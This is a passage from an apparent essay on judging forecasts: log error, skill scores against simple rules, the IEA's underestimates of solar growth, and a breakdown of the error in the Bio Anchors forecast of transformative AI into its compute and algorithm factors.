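Errors that cancel out in the total may not matter to a company planning transmission lines, but a coal mining company or a maker of solar panels needs an accurate forecast for its own energy source. Errors also cancel by luck, and the next set may all be in the same direction. Forecasts of effective compute can have the same problem. A forecaster who predicts twice the actual amount of hardware and half the actual gain from algorithms will get effective compute exactly right. Reviewers should score both factors, because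 a correct overall forecast can hide errors in each.

### Log error for quantities that grow many-fold

Absolute percentage error works well for total energy consumption, which changes slowly, but not for anything that grows tenfold, because a projection of a positive quantity can be 900% too high but never more than 100% too low.

*Log error* removes the imbalance:

log error = log₁₀(projected ÷ outcome)

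| Projected ÷ outcome | Absolute percentage error | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900% | +1.00 |
| 2 | 100% | +0.30 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 50% | −0.30 |
| 1/10 | 90% | −1.00 |
| 1/100 | 99% | −2.00 |

A forecast that is ten times too high now counts as the same size of error as one that is ten times too low, and a forecast that is off by a factor of a hundred counts as twice that error.

Which of the EIA's misses looks worst depends on whether error is measured as a percentage or as the base-10 logarithm of the projection divided by the outcome. In its 2007 outlook, the agency projected that coal would generate 2,489 billion kilowatt-hours in 2020 and solar 3.3 billion. Coal generated 773 billion and solar 130.7 billion. The absolute percentage error was much larger for coal, at 222% against 97% for solar. But the coal projection was about 3 times the outcome, while the solar projection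 was about one-fortieth of it. The log errors are +0.51 for coal and −1.60 for solar, so the solar error was about three times as large by this measure.

Which miss mattered more depends on the purpose. The coal miss was about thirteen times larger in kilowatt-hours, so someone planning the whole power system in 2007 would have cared more about it. Log error is the better measure of how well the forecaster understood a technology's growth.

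It also fits the way people usually make such projections, which is to choose a growth rate and extend it. The log error after a number of years is simply the yearly error multiplied by the years:

log error = years × log₁₀(projected growth factor ÷ actual growth factor)

The forecaster in the earlier example expects AI compute to grow 2.5-fold a year when it only doubles, so the log error after five years is 5 × log₁₀(1.25), or +0.48. If another forecaster expects doubling and compute grows 2.5-fold, the log error is −0.48. Their mistakes about growth are equally large, but their absolute percentage errors are 205% and 67%, respectively.

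Scoring by percentage error rewards low guesses. If a quantity is equally likely to end up at 1 or at 4, a forecast of 1 has an average error of 37.5%, a forecast of 2 has 75%, and a forecast of 4 has 150%. With log error, all three forecasts have the same average error of 0.30, which is a factor of two.

The EIA uses log errors for prices in its 2022 table showing the spread of errors, because price errors are lopsided in the same way. It kept percentages for solar and wind. Log error would not have helped with petroleum net imports, since a negative number has no logarithm. For total energy consumption, the choice between log and percentage errors hardly matters, since a projection 9.2% too high has a log error of 0.038, which converts back to 9.2%. For AI compute, the choice can reverse a ranking of forecasters, so they should agree on the measure before the outcome is known.

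## Comparing with a simple rule: the International Energy Agency's solar projections

Whether a 9% error is good depends on how hard the quantity was to project. The EIA's average error was 9.2% for total US energy consumption and 46.2% for solar generation, but the lower figure doesn't show that the EIA was more skillful at projecting consumption. Total consumption has changed so little in about thirty years that copying the latest figure into every future year could not have produced an error above 12.5%, and the error would usually have been much smaller. This simple rule may well have been more accurate than the EIA's large model.

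The copyist's rule is a *naive forecast*, a simple rule that a projection should beat. The two most useful ones are "no change" and "the past growth rate continues". The *skill score* compares a projection with such a rule:

skill score = 1 − (projection's error ÷ naive forecast's error)

Suppose a quantity stands at 60 today, a forecaster projects 120, and the outcome is 100. The forecaster missed by 20 and a forecast of no change would have missed by 40, so the skill score is 1 − 20/40, or 0.5. A perfect projection scores 1, one that misses by as much as the simple rule scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit. The simple rule may use only data that existed when the projection came out. The reviewer should also choose the rule before looking at the outcome, because anyone who tries enough rules will find one that beats the projection.

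### Flat lines under a rising curve

The IEA's solar projections are the best-known case of simple rules forecasting better than an expert agency. Analysts usually track solar power by annual additions, the capacity of the panels installed in a year, in gigawatts (GW). In New Policies, the central scenario of its 2018 outlook, the IEA projected that additions would fall to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*. The IEA later counted 605 GW of additions in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

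Later editions started from higher levels but also fell behind. PV Tech's *Solar and wind to dominate new installs* gives figures from the 2021 outlook, and its *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) gives installed capacity at the end of 2025.

| Outlook and scenario | Projection | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, New Policies | 90 GW of solar added a year by 2035 | 605 GW added in 2025 |
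| 2021, Stated Policies | 310 GW of solar and wind added in 2030 | 764 GW added in 2025 |
| 2021, Stated Policies | 2,550 GW of solar in place in 2030 | About 2,800 GW in place at the end of 2025 |
| 2022, Net Zero | Solar additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 | 605 GW added in 2025 |

The target years are still ahead, and additions could in principle collapse before 2035. But the third row is close to settled, because the world passed the 2030 figure about five years early and owners rarely take panels down after a few years.

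Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, charted this record and updated the chart for several years. A steep curve shows actual annual additions. The IEA's projections branch off it, one line for each edition, and nearly all of them are flat. In each new edition, the IEA started from the latest data and again projected hardly any growth in annual additions. Hoekstra asked "Do these guys ever learn?" when the 2018 line followed the same pattern.

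In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey checked Hoekstra's chart by having a colleague plot annual installations from the 2017 and 2018 outlooks, using the other scenarios as well as the central one. The plots confirmed the flat line, at around 100 GW a year. They also showed how strongly the projections depended on policy, which Hoekstra's chart could not show. In the 2017 outlook, annual installations in 2040 nearly doubled if governments renewed their expiring policies, and roughly doubled again if governments adopted much more ambitious ones. Koomey concluded that the IEA treated policy as the main driver of solar growth, and perhaps the only one.

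The widest review, published in 2025 in *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews*, covers every outlook from 1993 to 2022. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland summarize it in *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development*. They found that the IEA had projected total energy demand largely accurately but had greatly underestimated renewable electricity, especially solar. Even the 2022 Net Zero scenario had annual solar additions peaking at 657 GW. They put actual additions in 2024 at 593 GW, close to that peak sixteen years early.

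These reviewers argue for an energy system that runs entirely on renewables. Their model of such a system has 63,400 GW of solar, four times as much as the IEA's Net Zero scenario has in 2050. Christian Breyer was already accusing the IEA of "serious errors" in 2015, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). Their views don't affect the comparison of old projections with outcomes, which anyone with the old editions can repeat.

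The IEA's good result for total demand should also be compared with a naive forecast. World energy demand grows slowly and fairly steadily, so extending the past trend in a straight line would also have come close. The IEA's projections may have been accurate without adding much to that simple method.

### The skill of the 2018 outlook

The 2018 outlook is a good edition to score because 2025 is seven years after it. Solar additions were around 100 GW a year when it came out. A straight line from there to the outlook's 90 GW for 2035 gives roughly 96 GW for 2025, which is 509 GW below actual additions.

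Assuming no change from the latest figure gives a forecast of 100 GW, which misses by 505 GW. The IEA's projection misses by 509 GW, so its skill score is 1 − 509/505, or −0.01, meaning the IEA's model did no better than the no-change rule.

"Past growth continues" is harder to apply, because the forecaster has to decide how much of the past to use. A reader named James Wimberley, commenting under pv magazine's article that November, proposed a "toy model" that would just extend the growth rate of the last five years. Additions had roughly tripled in that time, which is about 25% a year. A forecaster with a longer memory might have used the average that Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, give for the energy produced by solar panels, which is 44% a year over thirty years. Starting from 100 GW in 2017, the rules give these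 results:

| Simple rule | Its figure for 2025 | Its miss | Outlook's skill score | Outlook's skill score, using log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 GW | −505 GW | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 25% growth a year | 596 GW | −9 GW | Far below zero | Far below zero |
| 44% growth a year | 1,849 GW | +1,244 GW | +0.59 | −0.65 |

The five-year rule was almost exactly right, missing by 9 GW. The outlook missed by more than fifty times as much. The exact skill score is not useful here, because dividing by such a small miss makes it very sensitive to small changes in the data.

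The thirty-year rule's projection was three times the actual figure, while the outlook's was less than a sixth of it. The outlook therefore had the smaller error in gigawatts, but the rule had the smaller log error. As with the EIA's coal and solar misses, a reviewer could reach either verdict by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

The luck of the five-year rule also shouldn't count for too much, because any constant growth rate from zero to about 35% a year would have had a smaller error in gigawatts than the outlook. A forecaster could have beaten the outlook without knowing the right rate, just by assuming that a fast-growing market would keep growing somewhat.

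The choice of estimate for 2025 solar additions doesn't affect this comparison, because the outlook's figure is less than a sixth of even the lowest, the 605 GW the IEA gave in April 2026. By November the IEA was using 634 GW. The trade association SolarPower Europe counts 664 GW, measured as direct current, according to PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026*.

### Why the lines were flat

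Koomey's reading of the scenarios suggests the first explanation. If only policy drives solar, holding policy constant keeps annual additions constant, which makes the projected line flat. Koomey objected that if policy had produced years of growth, the same policy should have kept producing growth. That objection isn't decisive by itself, because a fixed policy can keep additions steady without making them grow. For example, a government that pays for 10 GW of panels a year will keep getting 10 GW a year.

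The argument from costs is stronger. Each time the total number of solar panels ever made has doubled, the cost per panel has fallen by 20–25%. If a round figure of 500 GW were already installed, adding 100 GW a year would double the total twice within fifteen years and cut costs by 36–44%. The same subsidy would then pay for far more panels, and more people would buy them without a subsidy. Yet in the flat projection, annual sales don't rise for two decades even though panels get much cheaper.

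Limits inside the models may be a third cause. Koomey suspected that the IEA's model capped the share of electricity from wind and solar to represent the difficulty of running a grid on them. This was an informed guess, because Koomey had worked on a study of the EIA's model from 1999 and recalled three layers of arbitrary limits that held wind power back even in scenarios with high carbon taxes. As far as Lopez and colleagues could tell, the IEA's model included large grid batteries but no home batteries or parked electric cars, and it made little use of surplus solar power to produce fuels. With fewer ways to store or use midday electricity, a model will project fewer solar panels. Sven Teske of the University of Technology Sydney reviewed two decades of outlooks in *IEA World Energy Outlook* and found assumptions, biases and blind spots that favoured fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon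 capture and held back renewables.

The IEA usually replies that none of its scenarios is a forecast. A critic in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) summed up this defence as using the disclaimer to excuse every error while hiding how the model works.

The reply has some merit, because governments did adopt policies that the older scenarios left out. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a wave of them contributed to the largest of the IEA's upward revisions, described in Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*. But policy cannot explain the whole miss, because the costs and the limits on growth were the IEA's own assumptions and had nothing to do with what governments later decided. The IEA also invites people to read its middle scenario as more than one possibility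 among many. According to Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, the 2024 outlook called Stated Policies "the prevailing direction of travel". Outsiders cannot rerun the IEA's old models with the policies governments later adopted, so they cannot tell how much of the miss came from policy.

### Trends against models on cost

Way and colleagues tested whether forecasters could have done better on costs by using a simple rule properly. Their rule is Wright's law, under which cost depends on how much of a product people have ever made:

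cost = *a* × (total production so far)^(−*b*)

Each doubling of total production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). For solar panels, a fall of 20–25% per doubling means *b* is between about 0.32 and 0.42. Way and colleagues use a version of the rule that also gives a range of likely error, based on how erratic the past data were and how many years they cover.

The rule had already passed a test on historical data. Researchers picked past dates and, using only the cost data available up to each date, forecast the costs of 50 technologies up to twenty years ahead. Across roughly 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method predicted at every horizon.

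The models that inform international climate policy did much worse on solar. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of a solar installation would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year, and none of the projections reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over the ten years, costs fell by about 80%, compared with 23% in the average projection.

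The IEA was not among those nine teams, but Way and colleagues also plotted its projections of the cost of solar electricity. They used only the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress, and the projected costs were still consistently too high. This counts against the "not a forecast" defence, because weak policy assumptions cannot explain errors in scenarios with strong policies. A forecast from 2010 that used the plain version of Wright's law came far closer to solar costs in 2020 than anything the IEA or the climate modellers had produced at the time.

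Many of the climate models also contain Wright's law, but their builders add *floor costs*, levels below which a technology's cost can never fall, and caps on how quickly it can spread. They do this because some models calculate the cheapest path assuming perfect knowledge of the future. If enough production will make solar cheap, such a model may build an absurd amount at once. But nobody knows where the limits should be, and the modellers set them too tight. Real solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors. Such limits also push projections in only one direction, towards too little solar at too high a price.

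The advantage of simple rules is smaller than it looks, however. When Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on solar, they used the number of panels that were later installed. A forecaster in 2010 did not have that number, and one who took it from the IEA would have projected a slow fall in cost. A rule that lets costs fall by a fixed percentage each year needs no such input, and it has done about as well in tests. Way and colleagues also note that most technologies never get steadily cheaper. Fossil fuel prices, after inflation, are close to where they were 140 years ago, and the cost of nuclear power has risen. They consider the big models' projections better for fossil fuels than for solar. So before using a trend, a forecaster must correctly identify the technology as one of the few that have a lasting one.

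### The newest outlooks, and growth that slows

In its 2025 outlook, the IEA again projected nearly flat annual solar additions. In its Current Policies scenario, they average 540 GW a year until 2035, about the 2024 level, as pv magazine reported. The IEA now gives a concrete reason, the difficulty of integrating so much solar power into grids. It still assumes that cost reductions will slow markedly. PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar* reports that solar costs have fallen by 90% since 2010 and that the IEA expects them to fall another 40% by 2035. The annual decline would therefore slow from about 14% to 5%.

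Not all of the agency's solar projections are flat: Evans reported in 2025 that solar grows by 344% by 2035 under the Stated Policies scenario. Evans also found that the main scenarios in the 2026 outlook differ little from the previous year's, despite the oil crisis in the Strait of Hormuz.

The IEA also publishes a renewables report whose figures it calls forecasts, so the usual defence that its projections are not forecasts does not apply. In October 2025 it cut its forecast for renewables by 5% and expected nearly 600 GW of new solar that year, as pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reported. The solar figure was close, but this was an easy test because less than three months of the year remained. The IEA also expected about 3,600 GW of solar additions from 2025 to 2030. A year later it expected the same amount from 2026 to 2031, according to Touriño Jacobo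 (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*. Both forecasts average about 600 GW a year, so the IEA was again projecting flat annual additions.

Critics still point to the IEA's underestimates, as in a new book's chart presented in *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth* (Hannam, 2026). But the IEA's latest projection of roughly flat installations may be right. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects the world to install 547 GW in 2026, 14% less than in 2025 and the first fall in over a decade. The IEA expects 632 GW in 2030. BloombergNEF, a research company without the IEA's history of underestimates, expects 556 GW in 2026 and 658 GW in 2030. SolarPower Europe, whose counts are higher, also forecasts a fall in 2026, to 612 GW, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*.

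The gap has therefore closed for the current year. We don't know whether it has closed for the 2030s, since the old projections also looked reasonable in their first year. Lopez and colleagues expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, but it would now have to recover sharply for that forecast to come true.

China is the main cause of the slowdown. It accounted for over 60% of new solar capacity in 2025, and it changed its rules that year so that solar and wind producers must sell on the open market, for much less than before. BloombergNEF expects Chinese installations to fall by 37%. The IEA was wrong to treat policy as nearly the only thing that mattered, but one government's policy change was enough to stop the world market from growing, at least for a year. The slowdown also surprised specialists. As late as August, BloombergNEF expected 649 GW for 2026.

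The rule that was most accurate for 2025 does badly for 2026. Growth of 25% from the IEA's 634 GW would give 793 GW in 2026, which is 45% above what the IEA now expects. "No change" would be only 16% above that. A forecaster who had learned from Hoekstra's chart that growth always continues would have switched to the growth rule just as it stopped working.

Solar output cannot grow at a steady rate forever. Solar panels produced a little over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025. If their output kept growing at its thirty-year average of 44% a year, within seven years it would exceed all the electricity the world now uses. Successful technologies usually follow an S-curve, in which fast growth tapers off as the market fills up. But an S-curve is hard to use in place of the growth rule because it looks almost the same as exponential growth in the early years, so early data give little indication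 of when growth will slow. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis on energy technologies, also found that the standard ways of fitting such curves are biased.

AI forecasters face the same choice of rules, but with much faster growth. "No change" is too weak a benchmark for a projection of AI compute, since almost any projection that includes growth would outperform it. "Past growth continues" is a serious benchmark, but an early trend in training compute did not last, and the choice of years matters even more than it did for solar. Forecasters should publish the figures from both rules beside their projection, along with the years used to measure past growth. If the projection departs from the trend, as the IEA's did, readers can then ask what is expected to change the growth rate and later check whether it did.

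## Tracing an error to the assumption that caused it

A skill score can show that a projection did worse than a simple rule, but not why. The error may come from the inputs or from the model, and the remedies are different. A forecaster who assumed too high an oil price needs a better source of oil prices, but if the price was right and the model responded wrongly to it, the forecaster needs a different model.

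### Wrong inputs or a wrong model

The split between policy error and model error in the electric vehicle example extends to any input that the evaluator can correct in a rerun of the old model:

input error = original projection − rerun

model error = rerun − outcome

In an invented example, a forecaster expects an economic boom and projects electricity sales of 110 units. The boom never comes, and actual sales are 105. Rerunning the model with the true rate of economic growth gives only 98 units, so the input error is +12 and the model error is −7. These errors partly cancel, which leaves the original projection only 5 units too high. If the forecaster corrects only the economic assumption, the next projection will probably be worse, because the model will still underestimate demand and optimism about the economy will no longer offset it.

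Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on solar power using the actual number of panels, as a rerun of a forecast would, so any remaining error came from the law itself.

If the projection is a product of factors, the evaluator can trace the error without rerunning it, because the factors' log errors add up to the total log error. Each factor's share is its log error divided by the total. The evaluator should publish the log errors as well, since shares become meaningless when errors cancel. In the earlier example, the projection had twice the actual hardware and half the actual algorithmic gain, so the log errors are +0.30 and −0.30, the total is zero, and the shares are undefined.

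When a projection multiplies many inputs together, its error depends heavily on whether the inputs are wrong in the same direction. If each of five inputs is off by a factor of two, in unrelated directions, the product is typically off by a factor of about five. If all five are off in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 32.

### The causes the EIA names

In its 2026 review, the EIA explains its main misses like this:

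| Miss | Causes the EIA gives |
|---|---|
| Energy use too high | Later efficiency laws, standards and building codes; slow growth after 2008; the pandemic; a shift to less energy-intensive business |
| Wind and solar too low | Repeated extensions of tax credits; state mandates; falling costs and higher output per installation |
| Natural gas production too low | Longer horizontal wells, better fracturing and higher recovery from shale |
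| Coal use too high | Cheap shale gas in the 2010s; environmental rules in the 2020s |
| Petroleum net imports too high | The same drilling advances applied to oil; the end of export restrictions in 2015 |

The EIA takes its economic growth projections and oil-price paths from outside its model, so these are inputs in the strict sense. It also deliberately assumes that laws won't change, which biases the results in known directions. Besides putting wind and solar too low, the reference case tends to put energy use per dollar of output too high, because new laws have generally reduced it. A reader who wants a forecast can adjust for both biases in advance.

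The EIA itself misjudged shale productivity, a technological assumption. That one mistake led to misses in gas production, gas prices and gas imports, and also in coal use, because cheap gas displaced coal in power plants. Counting each forecast separately gives four errors, but the EIA could have fixed most of them by changing one assumption.

The EIA doesn't say how much each cause contributed, and explanations made after the fact deserve some checking. It cites the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act as one of the laws behind its overestimates of energy use. But by the EIA's account, energy use had been roughly flat since the mid-2000s, so that law can explain only a small part of the overestimates.

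### What remains after correcting the inputs

With enough editions, outsiders can estimate the model error without access to the model. Fischer, Herrnstadt and Morgenstern (2009), in *Understanding errors in EIA projections of energy demand*, did this for 22 years of EIA projections. In simplified form, the method is a regression:

demand error = *a* + *b* × (economic growth error) + *c* × (oil-price error) + *d* × (weather error)

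The constant *a* is the average error that remains when the EIA got all three inputs right. Fischer and colleagues found that the EIA persistently underestimated total energy demand, by an average of 2% a year over horizons of one to five years. For 14 individual fuels and sectors, they found errors of up to 7% a year, mostly in the same direction over time. The biases were significant across all five years for renewables and natural gas in power plants, diesel-type fuel for transport, and electricity in homes.

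This result is surprising because Winebrake and Sakva had found almost no average error in the EIA's five-year forecasts of total consumption from 1982 to 1998. If both findings are right, wrong inputs must have raised the projections and offset the model's tendency to project too low, as in the invented example. This is only a likely explanation, because the two studies cover somewhat different years and horizons.

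The EIA's bias changed direction after 22 years, so adding 2% to its later projections would have made them worse. All eight outlooks from 2002 to 2009 were already too high four years ahead, and the 2008 crisis explains only part of the overestimation.

Fischer and colleagues controlled for growth, oil prices and weather but not for changes in law, so the constant in their regression includes the effect of, say, an extended tax credit as well as flaws in the model.

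### Two forecasts built from compute

People have tried to trace one well-known miss in AI forecasting this way. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when developers might be able to afford the compute to train *transformative AI*, which she defined as AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. People usually call the report Bio Anchors because it uses the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much compute such an AI would need.

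Epoch AI's summary gives the median requirement and the weight for each anchor, assuming the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | FLOP needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short training tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium training tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
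| Brain-sized neural network, long training tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

"Short" and "long" refer to the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change made the AI better or worse. It could range from one second of experience to a billion seconds (about 32 years), and Cotra named it as the largest source of uncertainty.

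Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford that much. In Bio Anchors, algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of compute halves every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025. All three trends eventually hit limits. This gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

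Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model (2023) starts from the same idea and adds feedback. AI that can do part of AI research speeds up the rest, and investors spend more once they see the returns. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed both forecasts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) and says this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### Dividing the error among the factors

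Alexander considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible and attributes the error to the assumed growth rate of effective compute. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the estimate based on Epoch AI's data is 10.7-fold. They expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year (a factor of 1.3), but the estimate is 200% (a factor of 3.0).

Alexander drew on a 2025 update of the Takeoff Speeds model by John Crox, who gave different totals: about 2.5-fold expected and about 12-fold estimated. Dividing each total by its algorithmic factor gives the growth in physical compute, and the log errors then give these shares:

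| Factor | Alexander: expected → estimated | Share of log error | Crox: expected → estimated | Share of log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 → 3.6 | 23% | 1.9 → 4 | 47% |
| Algorithms | 1.3 → 3.0 | 77% | 1.3 → 3 | 53% |
| Effective compute | 3.6 → 10.7 | 100% | 2.5 → 12 | 100% |

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson "got killed on algorithmic progress". His figures support that, but on Crox's figures, physical compute contributed almost as much to the error.

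Most of the disagreement is about what the forecasters expected. Crox took the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which chips' share of world output grows 19% a year, the share of chips that developers use for training grows 55%, and the world economy grows 3%. Together these multiply to a factor of 1.9 a year. For Bio Anchors, the doubling times after 2025 give annual factors of 1.41 for spending, 1.32 for prices and about 1.3 for algorithms. Their product is 2.4, which is close to Crox's figure and well below Alexander's 3.6. Cotra did expect training compute to increase rapidly between 2020 and 2025 and then slow down, so the 3.6 may describe those early years, and the verdict on the forecast depends on which period is used.

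The estimates of what happened differ less. Crox and Alexander both use Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. For growth in physical compute, Crox used fourfold a year, the low end of a range of four to five. Crox also noticed that Epoch AI's separate figures for growth in spending (2.6-fold a year) and hardware improvement (35% a year) multiply to only 3.5, although by its count the FLOP used in actual training runs grew 4.6-fold a year. Alexander's figure for physical compute, 3.6, is close to that 3.5-fold product.

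### Inside the algorithmic error

The error in the algorithmic factor can be split further. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models until each matched AlexNet, a model from 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took about 44 times less compute, so the compute required had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra then assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but not for a system that nobody has built.

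In log terms, about 30% of the miss came from this adjustment (from 1.68 down to 1.3) and 70% from the study itself (1.68 instead of 3.0). Some readers of Alexander's review have offered a less charitable explanation, that social pressure for a respectable date influenced the parameters. Cotra's adjustment did push the date later, but even without it the rate would have been far too low, and Alexander points out that hardly any other studies existed.

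The study did contain a warning, though. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on the review, notes that Hernandez and Brown measured much shorter halving times, from 25 days to six months, on other tasks, most of them harder and using newer kinds of model. Alexander also attributes the miss to researchers having already made the easy gains on AlexNet's task, while many remained at the frontier.

The threefold gain used so far is an estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, lists three similar figures: Epoch AI has the compute needed for a given performance halving every eight months, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guesses a fourfold gain a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate about threefold from the falling prices of open models. Within that range, the algorithmic share on Alexander's figures stays between 75% and 82%. Some critics think such estimates confuse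 making existing models cheaper with making new ones better, and Crox's most cautious scenario uses a gain of 1.5-fold. At that rate, the algorithmic share falls to 36%, and physical compute becomes the main source of the error.

Attributing the error this way is also somewhat circular. Researchers can count chips, but they infer the algorithmic gain from how well models perform for their compute. If models improve for some other reason, such as better data, the improvement tends to be counted as algorithmic progress. So it isn't very surprising that algorithmic progress accounts for most of an error about how fast AI would improve.

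### What a corrected date proves

Alexander reports that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030, "which matches the current vibes". Crox changed two things, so the match isn't by itself a good sign for the model.

| Change to the Takeoff Speeds model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
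| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 date is Crox's average across three scenarios that include both changes. Correcting the growth rates, the change that resembles a proper rerun, moved the date by less than six years. The other change cut the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Crox based this cut on a judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and called it the more debatable step. Nobody has observed the true requirement, so the new figure is also a guess. It may well be a better one, but Crox already knew that short timelines had become popular when making it.

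Bio Anchors itself allows a cruder check:

years needed = log(FLOP required ÷ FLOP of the largest model in 2020) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Alexander puts GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, at about 10^23 FLOP. The medium anchor, which has the most weight, requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Growth of 2.4-fold a year closes that gap in 2050, very near Cotra's median, although this calculation ignores the other anchors and all limits on growth. Correcting only the estimate for algorithms moves the date to 2035, correcting only the estimate for physical compute moves it to 2037, and correcting both moves it to 2031.

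Alexander's claim that fixing the algorithmic rate alone would have brought the forecast very close holds up fairly well on this check, but fixing physical compute alone would have brought it nearly as close. Evaluators should assign shares of the error in logs rather than in years. The two corrections take about 15 and 13 years off the forecast separately but only 19 together, so whichever one the evaluator makes first appears to matter most.

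Neither calculation tests whether the anchors are right, because many models with wrong requirements would also give a date around 2030 after someone adjusted their growth rates. Schneider-Joseph also found a problem with the anchors, which Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contain little information about the algorithms of 2020.

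The forecast also can't be checked against an outcome yet. Alexander compares it with what other forecasters now expect, and they could all be wrong. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, Cotra will have given that about an 8% chance. That would be a poor result, but it wouldn't refute the forecast, since events with an 8% chance do occur.

### The critics and the defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method in 2021. He thought the anchors had no real connection to how people would build AI, and that some new technique would make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that the date had to be earlier than 2050, because either deep learning would succeed soon or researchers would find another approach. Alexander considers this reasoning basically right. However, the new technique has yet to appear, and progress has so far come from more compute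 and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed.

Yudkowsky objects to that reading. He had written that even an advance within deep learning would break the forecast if it cut costs faster than by half every two years. He says such advances include reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning and models that use more compute while answering. A reply to Alexander makes a similar argument from GPT-5. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last. If models kept improving anyway, training compute was no longer the only source of improvement. Alexander thinks the effect was too small to matter across a gap of twelve orders of magnitude.

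The same reply also criticizes averaging the anchors. The evolution anchor depends almost entirely on the nervous systems of nematodes (tiny worms), and the reply argues that there is no reason to trust the middle of a range whose ends are absurd. Alexander answers that the high and low anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The date therefore depends little on the nematode estimate, but this also means that the other anchors did little except widen the range.

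The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that Moore's law (the long trend towards cheaper computing) would continue. Alexander thinks this was wrong, because AI is on course to reach the forecast milestone before the trend breaks. Nostalgebraist also complained that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent time on the wrong things, and this criticism has held up very well.

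The best defence of Bio Anchors is that Cotra published each factor separately, with the reasons for it, so critics could replace one number and see how the forecast changed. Outsiders still can't do that with the IEA's old solar projections.

### Finding the important factor in advance

Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She had spent less time on the algorithmic factor than on each of the model's other three main components. It turned out to be the largest source of error by both Alexander's and Crox's figures, though only narrowly by Crox's.

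A *sensitivity analysis* is supposed to catch this. The forecaster moves one input at a time across its plausible range and records how far the answer moves. Cotra did some of this informally and gave readers a tool for changing the settings. The crude formula above shows how a fuller analysis might have gone in 2020:

| Input | Range | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon length | Short to long anchor | 2043 to 2056 |
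| Halving time for algorithms, from older studies | 13 to 36 months | 2041 to 2051 |
| The same, including harder tasks | 6 to 36 months | 2033 to 2051 |

The effective horizon length looks like the bigger problem, as Cotra believed, if we use the narrower range for algorithms, but algorithms matter more if we use the wider one. A sensitivity analysis with too narrow a range would therefore have supported the wrong priorities. The figure of 13 to 36 months comes from an AI researcher's summary of an older study of six fields, and the six-month figure from Hernandez and Brown.

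A factor that has been little studied should get a wider range, but forecasters often give it a single number. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticized Bio Anchors for this. Alexander quotes him as saying the model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as fixed values instead of distributions.

A forecaster can avoid much of this by doing the sensitivity analysis with rough, deliberately wide ranges before studying any factor in depth. In Cotra's case, that would have taken an afternoon with a spreadsheet and shown that algorithms deserved a few more weeks of study and nematodes fewer.

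## Setting uncertainty ranges from past errors

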